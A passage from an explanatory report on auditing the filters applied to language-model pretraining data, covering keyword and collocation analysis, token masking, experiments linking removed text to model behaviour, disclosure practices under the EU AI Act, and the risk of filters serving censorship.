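The pairing rule probably catches many unrelated pages, because it ignores how far apart the two words are. The second half of a pair can be any of 336 terms, including everyday words such as *goals*. Suppose these terms together occur 2,000 times per million words and are scattered at random. A 500-word page that mentions a robot vacuum cleaner would then have a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a 2,000-word page would have a 98% chance. The chance of finding one within ten words of *robot* is only 4%. An auditor can count how many flagged documents have both words within ten words of each other. If few do, the rule is mostly flagging pages because they are long and mention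 a robot.

Collocation can also reveal when a filter has matched the wrong sense of an ambiguous term. The general AI vocabulary includes *transformer*, which can also mean a piece of electrical equipment, and *LLM*, which can also mean a law degree. If the filter removes every page containing these words, the retained set has no uses to compare, so the auditor has to look at their neighbours in the removed set. Frequent neighbours such as *voltage* and *substation* would show that the filter removed pages about electricity.

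To find out how much fiction and technology writing the filter removed along with its target, the auditor needs to calculate the removal rate for each type of text and read a random sample from each. The invented figures below are for a filter that flags 9.3% of a million documents.

| Type of text | Documents | Flagged | Flagged and about misbehaving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and essays about AI | 20,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 |
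| Software and engineering | 150,000 | 40,000 | 400 |
| Fiction | 30,000 | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| Everything else | 800,000 | 23,000 | 400 |

The filter removed 40% of all fiction, and nine out of ten of the removed stories had nothing to do with misbehaving AI. Fiction's vocabulary might still not stand out in an overall keyword list, because fiction makes up only 13% of the flagged documents.

The auditor can then exclude the blocklist's terms and find the words most overrepresented in flagged fiction compared with retained fiction of similar length. Top keywords like *starship* and *captain* would mean the filter removed science fiction in general, while *whispered* and *kissed* would mean it also removed stories that mention a robot only in passing. Host counts would show whether the flagged stories came from one large fan fiction archive or from many sites. The same steps would work for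 software pages, where the keywords might distinguish robotics manuals from ordinary product support.

### Masked tokens in documents that stay

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering on educational web text. Their document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Their token classifier labelled at least one token as medical in about 77% of all documents, so at least 59% of documents contained some medical tokens but would have passed the document filter.

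Some of those labels are wrong, and a model learns little from a single stray word, but it can learn from many small fragments. Rathi and Radford point out that the early language model GPT-2 picked up basic French from short French passages in English documents.

They also estimated how much less computing power a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered models did. To match their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about a thirtieth of the computing power used with document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth of that used when a placeholder replaced each medical token.

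Token masking removes no documents from the corpus, so counts of removed documents and hosts would be zero, and keyness based on whole documents would show no difference. Keyness based on tokens still works if the auditor has a record of which tokens the filter masked. Range becomes the number of documents or hosts in which the filter masked a word at least once. Tests should resample whole documents with their masks in place, because a filter often masks several words in a row.

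A token filter can also treat the same word differently in different contexts. In this invented example, the filter is supposed to mask *virus* in medical text and leave it alone in text about computers:

| Uses of *virus* | Total | Masked | Share masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near medical words | 6,000 | 5,700 | 95% |
| Near computing words | 4,000 | 200 | 5% |
| All | 10,000 | 5,900 | 59% |

The filter handled 95% of the uses in each group correctly, although the overall rate of 59% makes it look unreliable. The 300 unmasked medical uses are residual content, and the 200 masked computing uses are collateral loss.

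Word pairs need more care than single words, because a language model learns to predict each word from the words before it. Suppose the filter masks only *catheter* in the sentence *the catheter was sterile*. If masked words stay in the model's input, the model still learns that *sterile* can follow *catheter*, but it isn't trained to predict *catheter*. In that case, an auditor should count a pair only if the later word is unmasked. If a placeholder replaces masked words, both words must be unmasked.

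Rathi and Radford tried to restore their largest models' medical knowledge through further training. The version with placeholders needed about four times as many tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as the version that still received the masked words as input.

### Why word counts cannot certify absence

Even if a term no longer occurs in the retained set, the information may remain in other words. A page can explain how to insert a thin tube into the bladder without using the word *catheter*. The test set in *Deep Ignorance* included papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, but the researchers had instructed it to keep all technical terminology. The blocklist's high recall is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a plain-language explanation. The information may also appear in another language, and the researchers trained their classifier only on English.

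Searching by meaning, with embeddings or a language model, can find some of these paraphrases. It can't find a fact that a model could infer from several documents if no document states it. For example, a corpus might contain a train timetable but no statement that two towns are an hour apart by train. Rathi and Radford similarly point out that some text can improve a capability without containing the knowledge a classifier looks for. They also warn that larger models might learn a dangerous capability from only a few examples that the filter misses.

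A model may also be able to use information it never learned in training, which even a perfect audit of the training data couldn't rule out. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

An auditor can still make narrower claims that others can check. One is that no retained document contains two or more terms from a particular list. Another is that the filter caught 480 of 500 planted documents, including 60 of the 80 that avoided technical vocabulary. The second claim is more informative because it gives a miss rate for paraphrases, but only for the kinds of paraphrase the auditor thought to plant.

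## Whether changed word counts predict changed models

An audit counts what a filter removed, but most readers of audits want to know about the model. C4's blocklist removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English, and that figure would matter much less if models learned the dialect equally well from the remaining text. Audits usually rely on an argument like this:

1. A filter removed text about a subject at a higher rate than other text.
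2. A model trained on the retained set therefore saw less text about the subject.
3. The model therefore knows less about the subject, or treats the people concerned worse.

Word counts can establish what an intervention removed. They can also establish how much it reduced the model's exposure to a word, if the auditor calculates exposure from the final sampling weights and includes any later training stages. Keyness is a poor guide to exposure, since a word 11 times as frequent in the removed set as in the retained set may be only 9% rarer in the training data after the removal. Only training experiments can test whether reduced exposure changes the model, and their results are mixed.

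### Filters tested on 28 models

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile, a collection of 22 text sources. They tested them on 27 question-answering datasets and measured how much toxic text the models produced and how well they recognised it.

Models trained on data heavily filtered for toxicity produced the least toxic text, as the simple argument predicts, but they were also the worst at recognising toxic text. The model that recognised it best was trained on data with the *least* toxic documents removed.

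The effects of quality filtering were harder to predict from the text. Documents with high and low quality scores contained similar amounts of profanity, toxicity and sexual content, yet removing either group made models produce more toxic text. After the lightest filter, which removed 9% of C4, performance on academic questions rose by 6.4%, compared with 0.7% for questions based on web text, even though the quality classifier gave academic papers low scores. However, those scores came from academic papers in the Pile, and the study doesn't report how much academic text the filter removed from C4.

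Longpre and colleagues also removed one source at a time from the Pile. The table shows how performance changed relative to a model trained on the full collection.

| Source removed | Share of data | Wikipedia questions | Biomedical questions | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2% | −1.3% | +0.2% | +0.9% |
| Academic papers | 13% | −0.3% | −0.9% | +2.2% |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −0.3% | −5.8% | −1.5% |
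| Common Crawl | 27% | −3.2% | −4.6% | −5.9% |

Removing PubMed hurt performance on biomedical questions more than removing any other source, which fits the simple argument. But models answered academic questions no worse without the academic papers and clearly worse without the web pages, perhaps because web pages and books cover much of the same material.

The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model three times on each of 25 corpora, changing only the random seed. For some corpora, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points on most tests.

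### Toxic text and later training

Toxicity filtering also leaves less training data, which may explain some of the losses in *A Pretrainer's Guide*. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided this problem by keeping the amount of clean text constant. They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive posts. Models that saw more 4chan text recognised toxic text better, but they also produced more of it until 4chan's share of the training data reached 20%.

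The extra toxicity disappeared when the researchers applied methods for making models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' responses to one set of prompts. *Steering* shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text, and *preference training* uses pairs of better and worse answers.

| Method applied after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan text |
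|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Li and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity is easier to steer away from it. But toxicity under steering rose again when the share of 4chan text exceeded 10%. An auditor who counted slurs in the two corpora would have correctly predicted which pretrained model was more toxic, but not which would be more toxic after steering.

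O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering can durably suppress knowledge but not tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without precise knowledge. The type of filter also matters, even when the subject is the same. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse questions on a filtered subject, models pretrained with token filtering generalised the refusals at least as well as an unfiltered model, but a model pretrained with document filtering generalised them poorly.

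### Lexical match and benchmark scores

The best evidence that word counts predict performance comes from Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*. They measured how closely a corpus matches a benchmark with *unigram cross-entropy* (UCE):

UCE = −Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*)

Here *Q*(*w*) is a word's share of all words in the benchmark and *P*(*w*) is its share of all words in the corpus. UCE is low if the benchmark's common words are also common in the corpus. If a word makes up 1% of the benchmark and its share of the corpus halves, UCE rises by 0.01 bits.

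The researchers trained models of 0.4, 1.3 and 3.4 billion parameters on C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, and the smallest size on OpenWebText as well. On all ten benchmarks they compared, models trained on corpora with lower UCE were more accurate. The corpora contained nearly all of the benchmarks' vocabulary, so a search for missing words would not have revealed the difference. But comparing three or four corpora gives only weak evidence, because the corpora also differ in subject, style and quality.

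A second experiment varied UCE within a single corpus. Kim and colleagues ranked DCLM's documents by how much each one raised or lowered UCE for seven benchmarks. They kept the best 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% and trained models on 70 billion tokens from each selection and from the full corpus. Average accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points per bit of UCE in DCLM and about 8 in FineWeb-Edu. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no consistent trend.

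These slopes suggest that most single keywords have a negligible effect. If a word makes up 0.1% of a benchmark and becomes 9% rarer in the corpus, UCE rises by about 0.00014 bits. At 14 points per bit, that would lower accuracy by about 0.002 points. If a whole vocabulary that makes up 5% of the benchmark becomes half as frequent, the predicted loss is about 0.7 points, which would be hard to distinguish from variation between training runs. A benchmark devoted to the affected subject would show a larger loss. These are rough extrapolations, because the experiment selected whole documents and so changed more than word frequencies.

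The same study contains evidence that word frequencies aren't the whole explanation. A selection method based on embeddings lowered UCE less than the word-based filter did, but in one of four comparisons its models did at least as well on the seven benchmarks. UCE also failed to rank corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

These results seem to conflict with an earlier paper, *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, in which Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) found that models did no better on benchmarks that resembled their training data. But they compared the same model on different tasks, which vary in difficulty. For example, a model could tell whether a post came from a forum about bicycles or one about computer science theory, but could only guess whether it was written before or after noon, although both tasks used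 similar text. When Yauney and colleagues translated the same task into other languages, similarity did correlate with accuracy. An audit also compares corpora for the same task, so the results of Kim and colleagues are more relevant to it.

### Removing word pairs and retraining

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether co-occurring words cause a model to learn facts. The researchers used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data and saved checkpoints. They identified facts, such as which country a place is in, that a model had learned by a particular checkpoint. They then edited the batch of data just before that checkpoint and repeated that part of the training.

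One version of the experiment replaced the 0.5–4.7% of documents in the batch that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as *Paris* and *France*. The models' accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer. A harsher version replaced the 17–44% of documents that mentioned either half, and the models no longer learned the facts. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either version. Moving documents that mentioned both halves into an earlier batch helped the models learn some, but not all, of the facts sooner.

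Co-occurrence therefore contributes to learning, but pair counts alone don't fully predict what a model learns. If a filter removed 80% of the cases where *hormone* occurs near *transgender*, these results suggest that a model would learn the connection less well rather than not at all. Nadkarni and colleagues edited only one batch early in training, so the model could have learned from pairs in earlier batches. A filter applied to the whole corpus could have a larger effect.

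Replacing the documents most relevant to exam questions lowered accuracy on one set of science questions from 90% to 48% with documents chosen by keyword search, and to 59% with documents chosen using embeddings. The keyword search had the larger effect on all three question sets and both model sizes, which is encouraging for methods based on words.

### Skills learned from the remaining text

A model can also learn much of a skill from text that a filter keeps. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which no king was ever in check. When tested on positions with a check, these models ranked the player's actual move highest among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on all games.

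But the filtered models had not fully learned the rule. The researchers compared pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, where one move was legal in the first position and the other was legal in the second. The filtered models preferred the legal move in both positions in 65–78% of pairs, compared with 93–97% for models trained on all games.

In other experiments, Marosi and Antal kept all the text but trained the models on only a fraction *f* of the examples of a skill. They compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else. For replies to check, the odds that a model chose a legal move were those of a fully trained model multiplied by

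(*f* + τ) / (1 + τ)

where τ measures how much the rest of the corpus contributes to the skill. It fell from about 0.15 to 0.015 as the models improved. The table applies the formula to a position where a fully trained model has an 80% chance of choosing a legal move.

| Share of examples kept (*f*) | Chance of a legal move, τ = 0.15 | Chance of a legal move, τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 80% |
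| 90% | 79% | 78% |
| 50% | 69% | 67% |
| 10% | 47% | 31% |
| 0% | 34% | 6% |

The effect here is small when a tenth of the examples are lost and large when nine tenths or more are. The formula also worked fairly well for national capitals in a 7-billion-parameter model, but it was much less accurate for six other skills unless the researchers fitted it to each one. Auditors can use it to justify focusing on near-total losses, but not to predict scores.

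Marosi and Antal also filtered ordinary web text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a corpus that kept only 3% of its text about the programming language Rust. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained without the filter, and 18% of its programs compiled, compared with 45%. Filtering reduced the model's skill with Rust, but by far less than the 97% cut in Rust text.

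When the researchers then continued training the filtered model on unfiltered text, it closed half of the accuracy gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level. This figure excludes the Rust text that had passed the filter. With that text included, the filtered model had been trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at that level. A withheld skill took less training to learn as models improved, so an effect measured in one model may not last if the developer later trains it on other data.

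### Claims an audit can support

An auditor doesn't need to train a model to report how exposure changed. For example, others can check the data to verify that "the final training mix contains 80% fewer cases of *hormone* near *transgender*, and the loss came from 90 sites." The auditor should label "the model knows less about transgender health" as a prediction.

A filter is more likely to weaken a model's knowledge of a subject if it removed nearly all of the relevant text and few other sources cover the same material. An auditor should therefore report both the subject's keyness and the share of its text that remains, because the same log ratio can reflect a small loss or a near-total one.

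A filter can also change a model's behaviour even when a keyword list shows little change in word frequencies. The quality filters in *A Pretrainer's Guide* left the frequency of toxic words almost unchanged but still made models more toxic.

### A small training run to test a suspected effect

If an audit suggests that a quality filter harmed a model's knowledge of skin disease by removing pages about it, comparing models trained on the input and retained sets would not be enough. The filter changed many other things too. A better test varies the skin pages separately from the rest of the filter:

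| | Filter's removed skin pages left out | Removed skin pages included |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the filter applied | Retained set | Retained set plus the skin pages |
| Rest of the filter not applied | Input set minus the skin pages | Input set |

All models should train on the same number of tokens. The difference between the columns then estimates the effect of losing those pages, and the difference between the rows estimates the effect of everything else the filter did. The auditor should test the models on questions about skin disease and about an unrelated subject, where scores should hardly differ between the columns.

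Small models can provide useful evidence. Magnusson and colleagues found that results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would produce the better one-billion-parameter model in about 80% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. At their ratio of 100 training tokens per parameter, twelve small runs, three for each of the four datasets, would need about a quarter of the computation of one run at the larger size. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, this design could detect a difference of about 2.7 points between the columns. Small models often do little better than chance on hard questions, so the auditor should measure the probability they assign to the correct answer as well as their accuracy.

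The result can depend on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared DCLM with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. DCLM did better at one learning rate and worse at a slightly higher one. They recommend training small models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this gave nearly the same ranking as training larger models with settings tuned for each dataset. Their tests ranked whole datasets, so an auditor interested in one subject should still check the result at a second learning rate.

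Testing only a small model can also miss an effect that appears in larger ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that data choices usually affect small and large models similarly, even when the larger ones use 175 times as much computing power, but it reports exceptions when the small model is much smaller. In *A Pretrainer's Guide*, a mismatch between the dates of the training data and the test reduced the performance of models with 1.5 billion parameters but had almost no effect on models with 20 million. If a suspected effect is important, the auditor should repeat the test at two or more model sizes to see whether the effect grows.

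Testing many suspected losses separately would be expensive. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments in one training run by changing a different part of the data for each, which altered 1.8% of the data in total. They reproduced the results of five earlier studies and found negligible interference between experiments. An auditor could similarly restore the lost pages for a random half of the affected subjects and compare the model's scores on the two halves. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a more targeted method for a lost grammatical construction, which is to remove every sentence containing the construction and test whether the model can still judge it correctly.

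To test claims about how a model treats a group of people, the auditor should also measure that behaviour before and after the developer's usual later training. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, later training reversed the effect of toxic data.

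## Documenting an intervention so that others can check it

To check what a filter removed, an outsider needs the removed text, or at least counts taken from it. Most developers publish neither and instead describe their filters in words.

### What technical reports disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training corpora, most of which they found through six public leaderboards. They sorted the reported ways of keeping harmful text out of pretraining data into eight types, including toxicity classifiers, blocklists of web addresses and human review. They list no method for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Some of these models' developers may still have filtered their data. Two of the models, Alpaca and Zephyr, are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, so their makers had no pretraining corpus to filter.

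By 2024, the year of the newest models in the survey, most developers kept their filtering scripts and results private. Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, was one of a few exceptions.

Standard formats have not solved the problem. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the best known, the *datasheet*, in which a dataset's makers describe how they collected it, what it contains and what it is meant for. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent reports still follow such templates but fill them with generic statements. For example, the developers of Google's Gemma wrote that they used "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". A reader can't tell which classifiers they used, where they set the thresholds or how much text they removed.

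A developer can also document one kind of filter well and another poorly. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* gives token totals for each stage of quality filtering. Near-duplicate removal, rules and classifiers together cut the technical and English web text from 111.0 to 9.7 trillion tokens. The classifiers removed 55.0% of the general English tokens that reached them and 32.1% of the science and engineering tokens. Reflection didn't apply them to mathematics. Before choosing each rule, Reflection's developers inspected documents that the rule would remove.

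Reflection describes its safety filtering in one paragraph. It says that automated filters removed or redacted some personal data and sexual content, but gives no amounts, thresholds or examples. It also says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. This suggests that Beam's filters didn't target subjects such as weapons, though Reflection doesn't say so.

Gold and colleagues describe the filters for ELMOD, a German and English model with 2.7 billion parameters, more fully. They counted the documents left after each filtering stage for one crawl, which began with 2.3 billion pages in all languages. The table shows the losses calculated from their counts.

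| Stage | Documents removed | Share of documents reaching the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification (keeps German) | 2,282,018,886 | 99.2% |
| Line rules | 3,215,632 | 16.7% |
| Document rules | 12,263,338 | 76.7% |
| Blocklist of web addresses | 42,578 | 1.1% |
| Profanity filter | 33,421 | 0.9% |
| Deduplication | 1,783,949 | 48.9% |

These figures give the removal rate for documents at every stage, but not for any word, subject or site. They also leave out text the line rules cut from the documents that were kept.

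Gold and colleagues also trained a model on documents that had failed the document rules, and it scored lower on German benchmarks than the models trained on text that had passed. They report that pages with low educational scores often contained advertisements, social media activity logs or lists of links. Neither finding shows what the profanity filter removed.

Gold and colleagues report that their filter removes a document if more than 0.5% of its words are on the German or English version of the list used for C4. They chose a ratio so that the filter would spare documents with only an isolated profane word, but one listed word puts any document of fewer than 200 words over the threshold. C4's blocklist mostly removed long documents, whereas this filter may remove many short ones, such as a brief notice from a clinic that uses the word *sex* once. Reading a few hundred of the 33,421 removed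 documents would show how often this happened.

### Releasing the excluded text

Dodge and colleagues argued in 2021 that the makers of a web corpus should document what text they included, what they excluded, and the corpus's metadata, such as the sites the text came from. They released three versions of C4 so that others could check their findings. Recreating the corpus from its scripts would have cost each research group thousands of dollars.

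The least filtered of the three released versions has 1.1 billion documents and was filtered only for English. The other two are C4 with and without the blocklist, so anyone can compare them to find what the blocklist removed. The other filters are harder to audit because the release shows only their combined effect, which was to remove 64% of the documents and 86% of the tokens. An outsider would have to rerun these filters to find out what each one removed.

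Dodge and colleagues also opened a public page for reporting problems with the data and built a searchable index, but they committed to hosting the index only until the end of 2021. Later researchers can use such a resource only if someone pays to keep it available.

Word counts are easier to share than text, and they can be produced even for very large corpora. Elazar and colleagues built What's In My Big Data, a set of open-source tools that can process more than 35 terabytes of text on a single machine with 224 processors. They used the tools to run sixteen analyses on ten corpora, such as counting documents per site and finding the most common word sequences. A search index also returns every document that contains a given word, which provides the document counts needed for an audit.

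These analyses describe the corpora as released, so they cover only retained text. If a developer published the same tables for the input set, anyone could subtract one from the other to get counts for the removed set. This works well for single words but less well for long word sequences. There are too many of those to store separately, so the tools use a compressed table in which two sequences sometimes share an entry. If a filter removed one sequence 100 times and another in the same entry 30 times, subtraction would give a loss of 130 for both. An auditor should therefore recount any sequence that matters to a conclusion.

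### The European template for training summaries

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers have to name their main datasets, describe the text they collected from the web and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. They give the total size only within broad ranges.

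The template that the European Commission (2025) attached to the notice only partly covers filtering. It requests general information about the data "after pre-processing", meaning the retained set. Its section on data processing covers compliance with copyright law and the removal of illegal content. The notice mentions no duty to report the amount of text that quality or safety filters removed, and it protects the confidentiality of "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

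The list of domains can't fill this gap, because it covers only sites whose text the provider used for training. If a newspaper is missing from the list, the provider may have filtered it out, never crawled it, or used too little of its text for it to reach the top 10%.

The European Commission expects the summaries to help researchers study a model's risks and limitations, and to help companies that build on a model judge the diversity of its training data. Information about removed text would help with both, and a provider could add it in the template's optional fields.

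According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office supervises these models and has been able to take enforcement action since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary.

### An audit record

A usable record must show what a filter removed and let readers check that claim. The example below documents an invented filter meant to remove advertisements for illegal drugs.

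| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Filter and threshold | Drug-sales classifier, version 3.2; removes documents that score above 0.7 |
| Order of stages | Stage 6 of 9, after exact deduplication and before quality scoring |
| Total loss | 2 million of 200 million documents; 1.5 of 100 billion tokens; 150,000 hosts affected |
| Random sample | 10,000 removed documents, with the rule for drawing them |
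| Keyness | *methadone*: 24,000 of 60,000 occurrences removed (40%); log ratio 5.45, 95% interval 5.21 to 5.69 |
| Dispersion | *methadone*: losses on 3,100 hosts; 6% from the largest; removal rate without that host 38.5% |
| Collocation | *clinic* is near 12% of uses of *methadone* in the input set and 7% in the retained set |
| Human reading | 140 of 400 removed documents (35%) advertised drugs |

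A reader could conclude from this record that the filter removed a large share of the text mentioning methadone, a medicine for opioid addiction, and that no single site accounted for the loss. The filter removed a larger share of the methadone text about clinics than of other methadone text. The human reading suggests that only 30% to 40% of the removed documents were advertisements for drugs.

The version number matters because a retrained classifier can remove different documents at the same threshold. A developer that can't release the classifier can publish a hash of the classifier file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so an auditor who later gets access can confirm that it is the same classifier.

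The record should include a complete table of word counts as well as the sample. The 10,000 sampled documents would contain about 7.5 million tokens, including about 120 occurrences of *methadone*, which is enough to study. But if the filter had removed only 100 occurrences of a rarer word from the whole corpus, the sample would probably contain none of them.

Readers also need to know that the developer didn't choose the sample because it looked good. The developer can hash each document's web address and select every document whose hash falls in a range announced beforehand. Anyone with the same crawl and filter could then draw the same sample.

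Before counting collocations, the developer should publish the list of words to examine. A word such as *methadone* has thousands of neighbours, and some will show large changes by chance, so a developer or critic who picks the neighbours afterwards can make almost any filter look careful or reckless. Naming them in advance also reduces the number of tests to correct for. Doctors, lawyers and groups that a filter might affect could propose words too.

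Readers can check the whole record by confirming that the removed and retained token counts add up to the input count, in total and for each word. If they don't, the developer has miscounted or left out a step.

### Reasons for withholding information

For some filters, publishing a random sample of the removed text would defeat the filter's purpose. A filter for personal data, for example, removes mostly names, addresses and phone numbers. Developers could mask these details before releasing the sample. Gold and colleagues masked some personal details in ELMOD's training data, replacing email addresses, phone numbers, and bank and credit card numbers with placeholders because software can detect these reliably. They didn't try to mask names, which are harder to find.

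Word counts can also expose people, since a rare word may be someone's surname or username. A developer could publish counts only for words removed from at least 50 hosts, and give a combined total for the rest. The same limit would have to apply to the input and retained tables, or readers could recover the hidden counts by subtraction. The limit would also hide rare losses, such as when a filter removes the only detailed site on a subject. A trusted auditor could check the hidden counts privately.

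Copyright is a reason to be careful about publishing samples, but much less so for tables of single words, because nobody could reconstruct an article from them. Dodge and colleagues acknowledged that C4 probably contains personal information and copyrighted text, but released it. A more cautious developer could publish the sampled documents' web addresses and positions in Common Crawl, so that researchers can look up the text themselves. This doesn't work for corpora such as Beam's, because outsiders can't access the pages bought or licensed from private suppliers.

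The case for secrecy is strongest for filters that target dangerous knowledge. A list of the pages that a weapons filter removed would guide people to those pages, and the top keywords from them could serve as search terms. The developer could instead report the target vocabulary by category without naming the terms, for example that the filter removed 93% of the occurrences of 800 terms for laboratory techniques. The remaining keywords mostly describe collateral loss, so the developer could usually publish them after a specialist has checked the list. Keeping the target terms secret doesn't justify withholding the number of recipes or news stories that the filter removed.

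Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold details of quality filters than of safety filters. A quality score behaves roughly like a sum of log ratios, so a complete keyword table would let a competitor build a crude copy of the filter. Spammers could use the same table to write pages that pass the filter. Reporting losses by subject, or publishing the full table a year later, would reduce both risks. A developer gains less commercially from hiding how many medical pages its toxicity filter removed. Before the Commission finished its template, Open Future (2024), a European think tank, argued that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information about training content. Some developers also publish details that others keep private, such as the token totals for Beam and the filter settings for ELMOD.

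Even an accurate record can mislead readers if the developer chooses what to put in it. A developer with nine filters could audit only the two that look best, or report losses by document when losses by token are larger. Deciding in advance what the record must contain and requiring an entry for every stage make this harder, but readers still have to trust the developer's counts.

An independent auditor could verify those counts without the text leaving the developer's servers. The auditor would choose the words and the sample, run the counts there and publish only the results. This could answer most of the objections above, though the public would have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. The auditor would also need access to the input set, because otherwise the developer could delete embarrassing documents from the removed set before the audit began.

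### Filtering as censorship

A filter can also serve political purposes. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that techniques for making models safe work equally well for censorship. A classifier that finds bomb-making instructions could, with different training examples, find accounts of a massacre, and whoever controls the training pipeline decides which to remove.

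Ball and Hackemann recognise that any filter suppresses something, so they define misuse narrowly. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. They don't want alignment research to stop, because unaligned models can cause serious harm.

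They compare pretraining filters with two other methods a censor could use: further training, and controls on a finished model such as hidden instructions. Filtering requires the most computing power and expertise, but it is the most thorough, because a model can't provide information that was absent from its training data unless someone supplies it later. In practice, filters rarely remove all the information they target. Marosi and Antal's filtered model, for example, could still write some Rust programs that compiled.

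The evidence that anyone has censored pretraining data comes mainly from journalism. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* article, according to which Chinese companies remove "problematic" information from their training data and build lists of sensitive keywords. They report no measurements of the removed text. They also cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese, and they attribute the censorship to the Chinese government's influence over the text available for training.

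An audit could test the claim about company filters if the auditor had the removed set. Suppose a developer says that a filter removes spam, but the top keywords include the names of imprisoned journalists, and the losses come from hundreds of news sites. If random removals of similar pages don't produce the same list, the filter removes more than spam. Collocation analysis could reveal a less obvious pattern. *Tiananmen* might keep its overall frequency because travel pages survive, while *protest* and *1989* almost disappear from the text around it.

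The same audit would miss the influence on Western models that Ball and Hackemann describe. If a government deletes articles before a crawler reaches them, or discourages people from writing them, they never enter the input set, so no filter removes them. To find such gaps, an auditor would have to compare the input set with other text, such as older crawls or Chinese-language newspapers published abroad. An audit of pretraining data also can't detect refusals that a developer adds through later training.

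Word counts can't show why pages were removed either, because a court order, a badly trained classifier and an instruction from a ministry could all lead to the same removals. They also can't show whether a removal was legitimate. Ball and Hackemann accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins, and that researchers' judgements depend partly on their own backgrounds.

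A government or company that censors deliberately is unlikely to let auditors in, and it could falsify its records. Ball and Hackemann want independent auditors to have access to training data, but they also call for standard tests of political bias and missing information that auditors can run without the developer's cooperation. Such a test can show that a model avoids a subject, but not whether the cause is a pretraining filter, later training or a hidden instruction.

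Audit methods could also help a censor. Planting documents to see how many a filter misses works the same way whether the documents are about nerve agents or a banned political party, and a censor could use a list of the sensitive words that survived filtering to decide what to block next.
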